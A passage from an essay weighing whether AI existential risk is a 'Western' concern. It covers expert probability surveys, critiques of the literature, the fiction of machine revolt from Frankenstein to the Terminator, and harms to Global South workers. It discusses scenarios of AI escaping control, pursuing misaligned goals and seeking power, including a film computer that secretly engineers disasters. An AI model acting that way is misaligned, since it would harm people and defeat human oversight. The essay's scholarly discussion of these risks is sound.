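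His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers agreed at first but overruled them when NASA objected. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted thought the real chance was about 1 in 100.

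Price thinks AI needs a stricter standard than the shuttle because it puts 8 billion people at risk rather than a crew of seven. He suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit. Applied to all of humanity, that rate would mean 800 expected deaths. The comparison is hard to apply, though, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. It could be one model, one year or the whole century.

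Critics might say that the engineers had evidence for their probabilities and that nobody has any for AI. Price answers that this is a difference of degree, since the engineers had no large trials either, and people who must make a decision have to use whatever rough judgements experts can offer. That is true, but the difference is large. Thiokol's engineers were judging a part they knew, on a rocket that had flown before. The incidents of 2026 have given AI researchers something to examine, but the models involved were nowhere near able to threaten humanity.

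Price also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, named after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is big enough, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth seems to make the deal worthwhile. The objection is that anyone could similarly block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Price calls this a reasonable point and says that in practice people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

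This answer works better for people now alive than for future generations. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction still amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, so anyone who counts that way is still vulnerable to the mugger's argument. The principle also sets a low bar only for taking a risk seriously, and any particular remedy needs its own defence. Halting AI research, for instance, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and anyone who accepts the principle should take that possibility seriously too.

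### What experts say when asked for a number

Price's answer depends on whether the experts' probabilities deserve any trust. The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the newest expert panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute also ran a tournament in 2022 that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

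| Who answered | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI advances cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, same survey | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, same survey | The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% |
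| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as the first row | 40–60% |

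The question in the second row is closest to the killer-robots story, but its median is higher than the first row's. The two medians cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers.

The answers also varied widely around the medians. Even without the highest and lowest 5 percent, answers to the first question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts, but their figure still implies about 30 million expected deaths, far above Price's threshold.

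The 2026 panel is more recent but did not answer a question about extinction, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity need not be existential. The panel's figures depend heavily on the pace of progress, and some members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, as Carlsmith did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, counting a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as a possible catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if nothing changed. A million people are one in 8,000 of those alive, so this is not a forecast of existential catastrophe.

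Individual researchers have given even higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Estimates like these cannot be averaged because they concern different periods and conditions.

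Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. Only 15 percent of those contacted replied, which raises a second worry, that such people were more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers this second worry well in its *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5 percent.

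That last finding shows that committed worriers didn't produce the 5 percent, but it also suggests that people say 5 percent when they have barely considered the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts who are highly skilled at machine learning know little of the basic concepts of AI safety. The way a question is asked also affects the answers a great deal. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. In another study, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of the odds of rare events.

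A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the result was a "very different story" from the warnings of extinction. AI Impacts points out that the survey had a response rate of 4 percent. The two surveys may not conflict, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and worry more about something more likely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 did much the same, with 86 percent saying that false information spread by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. They were also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and their median estimate was below 50 percent for only one, taking actions to gain power.

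AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates, and the evidence supports no more than that. They refute the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI takes extinction seriously, but they can't establish whether the real probability is 5 percent or 0.05 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows how repetition can make such a number look firmer than it is. Kauk asked 241 language models the first question in the table. The middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers', and almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models were probably trained on published surveys and commentary, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

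### Eighty-one papers and what they leave out

Bareis and colleagues doubt that the academic literature can support the label. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI that used terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, and were left with 188 after removing duplicates, 110 after checking the abstracts and 81 after a closer reading. At least two of the three authors read each remaining paper, looking at how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it took into account.

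They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, using the Turing test, victories at chess and Go, or lists of tasks on which a machine would have to outperform humans. A considerable number also refer to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and tend to assume that machines will acquire them as their performance improves. These papers often switch from AI to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, without defining it properly. A few focus instead on what needs protecting, such as the right to life, however intelligent the machine is.

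Many of the 81 papers calculate probabilities and dates. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses seem authoritative and action seem necessary. They also object to the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which suggests a brief chance to prevent disaster. Most strikingly, they found that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI depends on, or who owns them. One exception is Dominic Leggett, who compares runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit.

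Bareis and colleagues recommend calmer language and a shift of attention from the worst imaginable outcomes to how companies and governments use AI now, since any future AI will grow out of those conditions. They also list questions to ask of any such paper, including whether its authors treat growth in AI's abilities as inevitable, consider ownership and regulation, and stand to gain from the attention. They conclude that existential risks from AI are better described as "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the present ones, than as plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

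That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because a risk can be real even if people believe in it for bad reasons. Bareis and colleagues accept that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, so to show that they are implausible, they would need arguments against the premises. Their main argument is Thorstad's, that physical limits on chips and falling research productivity make runaway growth in intelligence unlikely. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion, but the killer-robots story requires neither an intelligence explosion nor conscious machines.

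The sample also leaves out much of the case they criticise. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and a search of indexed publications misses most of these. Carlsmith's report, for example, was not a journal article, and one of its premises concerns the incentives to build dangerous systems. Their account of the politics is unreliable in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into American policy, although his 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes.

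The critics' point about material conditions is much stronger. These conditions bear directly on whether a machine could overpower the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. A paper that leaves them out has skipped the hardest part of that question. The critics are also right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement, but leaving out the number doesn't remove the guess. A government that gives extinction no priority has in effect judged it to be very unlikely or impossible to prevent.

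### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh accepts that AI poses an existential risk but questions how it would come about. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The killer-robots story usually takes this form. Ord made decisiveness part of the idea of an existential catastrophe, calling such a catastrophe "the point where we failed".

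In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms build up over time and weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial. The same mechanism can turn the failure of a single power station into a regional blackout. Other stations take on its load, some of them fail too, and the failures spread. A network with plenty of spare capacity absorbs the first failure, but a strained one may not.

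Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, and as a result have lost the trust they would need in an emergency. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, citizens who no longer believe official information may ignore instructions during an epidemic.

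The accumulative hypothesis doesn't require any machine to have goals of its own, so a person could reject the killer-robots story and still hold that AI is an existential risk. The hypothesis also blurs a distinction Hinton drew in 2023, when he said that Gebru's concerns, unlike his, were not "existentially serious". Surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs could count as existential risks, provided they weaken the institutions a society needs to recover. A biased hiring program, however unjust to applicants, would count only if it contributed to damage on that scale. Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm has existential implications, and keeps the requirement of unrecoverable collapse, unlike the proposal that harms to the Global South are already existential.

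The scenario meets some of Bareis and colleagues' demands, since it starts from economics, politics and the military instead of a machine in isolation, but it is no less speculative. Societies have survived plagues, world wars and depressions, and a weakened society is still far from one that can never recover. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which harms become irreversible. Without one, nobody can say which of today's harms are leading towards a collapse, or how much priority they should get as existential risks.

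## Western by origin: where the fear of machine revolt comes from

When Bostrom listed annihilation by a superintelligence among the existential risks in 2002, audiences had been watching artificial beings turn on their makers for eighty years. Critics who call the killer-robots story Western by origin are usually referring to this older fiction as well as the philosophy. Some critics trace the fear to slavery and empire, and others to the habits of Silicon Valley.

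### From Frankenstein to the Terminator

Stories about artificial servants are much older than stories about their revolt. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018, begins with the *Iliad*, in which golden handmaids with minds and voices faithfully serve the smith god Hephaestus. Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete, threw stones at pirates and invaders. The report calls him the first killer robot, but he was closer to an autonomous weapon, since he was doing what he was meant to do. Medieval Europeans told of a bronze head that could answer any question. Those tales end badly, sometimes with a terrified layman smashing the head, but the head does not rebel.

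Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for later stories of rebellion, though its creature is made of flesh. He turns to murder after his maker and everyone else has rejected him. Machines appeared as the threat a few decades later. Taylor and Dorin, who study the history of self-reproducing machines, found that writers applied Darwin's ideas to technology almost as soon as *On the Origin of Species* appeared. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, argued that machines were evolving much faster than people and would become their masters, and he called for a war to the death against them.

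Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them worldwide, until they unite and kill every human except one. In the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984, the rebels are a military computer network and its soldiers. Čapek wrote in Prague, so even this origin is Western only if the West includes Central Europe.

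Scientists who first raised the danger knew these stories. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control eventually, and referred to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to keep such a machine under control. So the critics are right that the academic argument has precursors in fiction. But Butler's machines resemble today's misaligned software more than the Terminator. They improve faster than people do, with people's help, and they have not been mistreated and hate no one.

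### Robots as slaves

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), people are frightened by a machine that wants something, regardless of how much it knows. In fiction, the machine very often wants freedom. In *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar who worked on AI narratives at Cambridge, compares robot uprisings with the long history of slave revolts.

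Dihal starts from the dream of a life without toil. People who achieved it did so by making an exploited underclass do the work. Machines then took over much of the heavy labour, which raised no question about how the machines were treated, because a steam engine has no mind. But if enslaved people were right to revolt, an enslaved machine that can think might be too. Dihal develops this argument through *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982), whose artificial people have escaped from slave labour in space, and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels, in which Socrates discovers that a city's labouring machines can think.

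The connection predates modern critics. In March 1824, when Parliament was debating slavery in the Caribbean, the foreign secretary George Canning argued against immediate emancipation by comparing a freed slave to the creature in "a recent romance", meaning *Frankenstein*, published six years earlier.

The story can also present the revolt as good news. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) discusses "Clear", a 1983 track by the Black Detroit duo Cybotron that celebrates machines taking over, erasing everything human and starting "a brand-new day". Western culture has therefore produced at least two versions of the revolt, a warning told from the master's side and a version that sympathises with the workers.

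Dihal's reading explains why film robots look human, resent people and act together. It explains much less about misaligned software, which has suffered no injustice. Software that pursues a badly chosen objective more closely resembles the broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants it to fetch water and doesn't know the spell to stop it. The broom has no grievance, but its master has lost control of it, as happens with the robots in *R.U.R.* An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the first of the Royal Society workshops, identified control and its loss as a recurring motif in films about AI.

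### Four hopes, four fears

In 2019 Dihal and Stephen Cave, the director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, published a study of some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and the fear it turns into when people lose control. For example, a nation that wants AI for military power may find that power turned against it.

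For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about these hopes and fears. The percentages below are for the fears and cover respondents who had heard of AI.

| Hope | Fear paired with it | Had heard of the fear | Concerned by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 13% | 38% |
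| Ease: machines do the chores | Obsolescence: machines replace people | 55% | 51% |
| Gratification: AI is the perfect friend | Alienation: people prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% |
| Dominance: AI provides smarter weapons | Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% |

The idea of a machine uprising was well known, but obsolescence was better known and worried more people. British people still feared losing their jobs after decades of films like The Terminator. Films may still have affected what people pictured, since a quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues suggest that this could lead the public to worry about gun-toting killer robots instead of biased algorithms.

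The four pairs are a useful summary of Western storytelling, but they can't show that any of the fears is unique to the West. All the works came from the English-speaking West, so Cave and Dihal had no stories from elsewhere to compare them with.

### White machines

A year later, in *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal argued that Western culture imagines intelligent machines as White, which they capitalise when they mean ethnicity rather than colour. Their film examples include the Terminator, RoboCop, the artificial people of *Blade Runner* and the voice of HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also searched Google for images of AI and found that most of the humanoid figures were white or White.

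Experiments suggest that people readily assign a race to robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a small humanoid robot to match the skin tones of White and Black people. Between 53 and 70 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, assigned the robot the corresponding race, and only 7 to 20 percent said that race did not apply. In a video game in which players were supposed to shoot only armed targets, they showed the same bias against robots coloured as Black that earlier players had shown against Black men.

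Cave and Dihal argue that intelligent machines are portrayed as White because Western culture has long attributed intelligence, professional skill and power to White people. The simplest explanation is that White designers and film-makers copy themselves without thinking, but Cave and Dihal consider this incomplete because the same industries have often given aliens non-White features. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature. They add that White robot servants allow a fantasy of leisure from which people of colour have disappeared. On this account, when White audiences imagine machines overtaking them, they imagine a superior version of themselves.

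The Royal Society report offers a related explanation for the fear. Colonisers justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they ruled, and someone who has absorbed that idea has reason to fear a being more intelligent than they are. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict who should be more afraid. Descendants of the colonised might find the danger unfamiliar, or they might recognise it because their ancestors faced a more powerful invader.

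The most important claim for existential risk is that these images distort which dangers people notice. Cave and Dihal suggest that portraying machines as White could focus debate on the risks to White middle-class men. Their example is employment, where commentators dwell on the threat to office workers although automation is likely to hit marginalised groups harder. They say that this and their other suggestions need further investigation, and they do not measure how images change people's priorities. Extending the claim from jobs to extinction would need separate evidence.

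Their film examples are also less clear-cut than they appear. Their only film still shows Alicia Vikander as the robot Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014). But Sonoya Mizuno plays another robot in the film, Kyoko, and a Black actress and a Mongolian actress play earlier models. Before she escapes, Ava covers her frame with skin taken from the Mongolian actress's character. Oscar Isaac, who was born in Guatemala, plays the robots' inventor.

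Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agrees that a racial hierarchy shapes these stories but thinks casting is a poor guide to it. Kyoko, a silent servant and sex slave, fits an old stereotype of Asian women, so her presence makes the film more diverse without making it less racist. Park also reads the Terminator as a "dark" figure, a savage who threatens a morally superior White humanity, and interprets stories of robot rebellion as expressing White people's fear of their own monstrosity.

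Park therefore disagrees with Cave and Dihal about the best-known killer robot, whom they read as an idealised White man and Park reads as White humanity's savage opposite. Both readings find race in the film, and both may be partly right. But a theory that fits whether the robot stands for the master or the savage is hard to refute with films and of little help in predicting which fears a culture will produce.

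### Corporations and TESCREAL

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the fear to business. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks people should recognise this behaviour because companies that pursue growth at any cost already act this way. In his view, the executives who run them assume that a superintelligence would behave as they do, and so have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He has since said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

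The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within a month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which accepts the resemblance but rejects the inference. Alexander argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them. Einstein was a superstar who drew money away from the humanities, so a critic could call black holes a projection of his career, but they would still exist. Alexander also says that Chiang has the history wrong, because the modern argument came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology executives took it up later. This only partly answers Chiang, because Yudkowsky's institute had moved to Silicon Valley and was taking money from investors there years before most people had heard of the argument.

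Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had used AI only as a way to discuss it. On that reading, the essay doesn't challenge the killer-robots story and may even support it. Alexander points out that Facebook, being made of people, "knows" that its users value offline friendships, yet has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This is an example of knowing what people value without caring about it, which Melanie Mitchell doubted a superintelligence would do.

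In a separate argument about the machines themselves, Chiang says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician lost in abstract theorems, as a destroyer. This bears directly on the premise about misaligned goals, but not knowing which form a superintelligence would take is also a reason for caution about building one.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas further back. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL, which according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, movements that hope to use technology to transcend human limits, often through superintelligence or space settlement. Rationalist ideology is that of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings. Gebru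 and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that movement's discriminatory attitudes persist, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers evade accountability.

Parts of the genealogy are well supported. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly and later came to fear it. Many of the people who first argued at length that a superior machine might kill everyone had also hoped for one.

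In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and questions whether the label for it is useful. There is reason to doubt that it is, since the label covers people who are racing to build superintelligence, people who want governments to ban it, and effective altruists whose main interest is malaria. Gebru and Torres could answer that builders and worriers alike treat superintelligence as the most important event in history, which is often true. But their paper is mainly about the ambition to build such a machine. Eugenics explains the hope of creating superior beings much better than it explains the fear of them, and Butler, Čapek and Turing had all described a machine takeover before most of the movements in the acronym existed.

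Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks, instead of a machine meant to do everything. This advice does not depend on the genealogy, and some people who fear extinction recommend something similar.

### Machine revolts outside the West

If the killer-robots story is distinctively Western, other cultures should tell it less, or not at all. Japan is the usual test case. The Royal Society report contrasts the Terminator, the stock British image of an intelligent machine, with Doraemon, a blue robot cat who is a child's friend. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was a friendly hero from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant remote-controlled robot with no will of its own.

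But Japanese authors have also written about machine revolt. Before creating Astro Boy, Osamu Tezuka published *Metropolis* (1949), in which an artificial being leads enslaved robots against humans. *R.U.R.* was performed in Tokyo in 1924. Friendly machines are common in the West too, from C-3PO to WALL-E. The two traditions differ in emphasis. Noema's *Uncanny Valets* also attributes Western fear of robots partly to Western stereotypes of the East as a place of bureaucratic control.

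Survey results don't fit the friendly-robot thesis well either. In 2007 Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of 467 people in seven countries, using a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, while Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not representative of any country.

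Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. They used direct questions and implicit tests, which infer associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with people than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with people. Academics are not typical of the public, and both studies asked about robots years before today's AI. The findings still count against the idea that the Japanese have a special affection for machines that Westerners lack.

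Older stories from outside Europe are better evidence about origins, since their authors had never heard of Frankenstein. Palladium collects several tales of inventions that go wrong. One is the golem of Jewish legend, a mud figure that escapes its maker's control, and others come from Finland, Egypt and India. Most are about disappointment or misfortune rather than revolt. The Finnish smith Ilmarinen, for example, makes himself a golden bride who turns out to be cold and lifeless.

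Stories of objects revolting also exist outside the West. In the *Popol Vuh*, the creation story of the K'iche' Maya of Guatemala, the gods make an early race of people from wood, who are heartless and forget their makers. Their cooking pots and grinding stones attack them, complaining that the wooden people burned and ground them every day. More than a thousand years before *R.U.R.*, painters of the Moche culture in Peru showed weapons and tools with arms and legs taking people prisoner. In a medieval Japanese tale, discarded household tools come to life and kill people in revenge, until Buddhist powers subdue them. None of these objects is a machine in the modern sense, but the Maya and Japanese stories have the plot Dihal describes, in which used and discarded servants turn on their masters.

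Modern non-Western stories of machine revolt are easy to find, though their makers had certainly seen Western films. In the Tamil blockbuster *Enthiran* (2010), a robot turns on its inventor and builds an army of copies of itself. In the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a computer turns out to have been engineering some of humanity's disasters.

Histories of the idea can miss such material. Taylor and Dorin, for example, acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and may have overlooked sources in other languages. Cave, Dihal and their colleagues set up the Global AI Narratives project partly to correct this. In slides for a 2018 meeting at the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, Dihal announced workshops in Japan, Singapore, Africa, South America, South Asia and China. The resulting book, *Imagining AI* (2023), is organized by region. It presents visions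 that vary widely with religion, philosophy and literature, and, in the Social Science Research Council's description, new ones that arise where local stories meet mainstream Western ones. This variety and mixture doesn't show how common the fear of revolt is in each place.

A psychological explanation would make the fear human rather than Western. Gulf News' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* argues that a thinking object unsettles people because it breaks their assumption that mind and matter are separate. They resolve the discomfort by treating the object as an agent with a will, then mistake their own fear for a threat from the object. This would explain vengeful pots as well as robots, but not why readers loved Astro Boy, who also has a mind.

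The line of fiction from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films is Western, and so is the academic argument, but the broader idea that creations may rise against their makers is not.

### The genetic fallacy

A purely Western origin would not refute the killer-robots story, just as a European origin does not refute germ theory. Judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In Alexander's example, Hollywood celebrities campaign about climate change, and some powerful people in Hollywood have behaved appallingly, but neither fact changes what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere.

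The origin of a belief does matter when it is the belief's only support. Someone who expects a takeover because of the *Terminator* films has no good reason to expect it, since the studio would have made them whether or not the danger was real. The off-switch calculation, by contrast, does not depend on fiction. Expert forecasts fall in between. Some of the researchers in the 2023 survey who had barely thought about the subject may have been reporting how familiar the story felt. To the extent that they were, the story's history in fiction is a reason to trust their forecasts less.

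A story's origin can also help explain why people notice one danger before another. According to the Royal Society report, stories need conflict, studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes, and journalists in a hurry use images that everyone recognises. A program that quietly marks down some job applicants offers no villain or chase. People who grew up with other stories might ask other questions first. Tetsujin-28, for instance, obeys whoever has the remote control, so a reader who grew up with it might worry about who holds the controls before worrying about what the machine wants.

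The same report warns that false fears can lead to bad regulation and keep useful technology off the market. But its discussion of nuclear power includes the view of some workshop participants that public fear had helped to build a concern for safety into the industry. A frightening story can therefore draw attention to a real danger as well as an imaginary one, and the story's origin doesn't show whether the danger is real.

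## Western by stakes: the case from the Global South

Whoever first told the killer-robots story, people can still ask whose dangers it puts first. Critics who call it Western by stakes object that it lets a possible disaster for everyone outrank damage that poorer countries already suffer. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argue that some of this damage is itself existential. They were doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden when they wrote the essay for the AI Now Institute in 2021. Their argument has four premises:

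1. Philosophers define an existential risk by what would end humanity or stop it from reaching technological maturity.
2. This definition directs attention to single blows, such as an asteroid or a superintelligence, and away from the vulnerability and exposure of the people a danger reaches.
3. Colonialism left people in the Global South more vulnerable, and AI built in the North already threatens their survival through war, lost work and environmental damage.
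4. These threats match the ones in the usual accounts in magnitude and moral significance.

Singh and Vale conclude that the threats to Southern populations deserve at least as much concern as a machine takeover, and in places they say these threats deserve more.

The point about vulnerability is sound. In 2010 an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy as one in Haiti six weeks earlier, yet about 500 people died in Chile and at least 100,000 in Haiti, where buildings were much weaker. But vulnerability explains only why a danger does more damage in one place than in another, not why the damage would be as great as the death of everyone. The argument relies on its fourth premise to show that, and Singh and Vale don't estimate how many people the three threats might kill or whether the survivors could recover.

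### The three examples since 2021

Singh and Vale's military example is autonomous weapons, which they say Northern countries mostly use against Southern populations. Much of their evidence on civilian deaths concerns remotely piloted drones, but AI's role in war has since grown. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, cite reports that the Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to identify targets. They also mention accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. The example is therefore stronger than it was, but the description "engineered in the North, used on the South" now fits it less well.

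Singh and Vale's economic example was call centres. They quoted a business report that put companies' use of chatbots at less than 10 percent of the time before the pandemic and almost 25 percent by early 2021, with a possible rise to 35 percent by the end of that year. They expected this change to leave large parts of the population in places like the Philippines without an income, threatening their survival.

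The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes the country's call centres, kept growing after 2021, and nothing so far resembles a threat to anyone's survival. But today's models can do far more of the work than the chatbots of 2021 could, so Singh and Vale may still prove right about the jobs.

Their environmental example is harder to check. They argue that AI increases mining and electronic waste, and that Southern countries, with weaker regulation, will suffer more of the harm. That is plausible, but the evidence they cite on waste includes a 2013 study of Ghana and a report on discarded phones in India, neither of which shows how much of the damage comes from AI.

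### The people who made the chatbot safe

Singh and Vale's three examples leave out a better documented harm. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes how Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Sama also worked for OpenAI, which needed labelled text to train a filter that would keep descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture out of ChatGPT. Time reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling such passages. ChatGPT's users, many of them in rich countries, got a safer product because workers in Nairobi spent their days reading this material.

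Many people who worked for Sama have gone to court or organised. Thirty former moderators are suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings each, a little under $1 million. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, counts more than 100 former workers who want someone held responsible for their working conditions. The companies can contest these claims, but Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots, and reported on the Data Labelers Association, which is trying to change that.

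Sama then lost a Meta contract and announced in April 2026 that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it was selling off its assets and blaming the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026).

This is strong evidence for one part of the stakes claim, that Northern companies gained from the work while Southern workers suffered much of the harm it caused. But the conflict isn't simply between North and South, since Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and many of the workers wanted to keep theirs on better terms. The case also doesn't need the word "existential", because employers who underpay and traumatise their staff are doing wrong even if no population's survival is in question. Using the word invites an argument about whether it applies,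 which the employers would probably win.

### Who sets the agenda

Another version of the criticism is about who decides what counts as a problem. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They distinguish metropoles, the centres that set the rules, from peripheries, which are subject to them. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so this criticism came partly from inside a leading AI laboratory.

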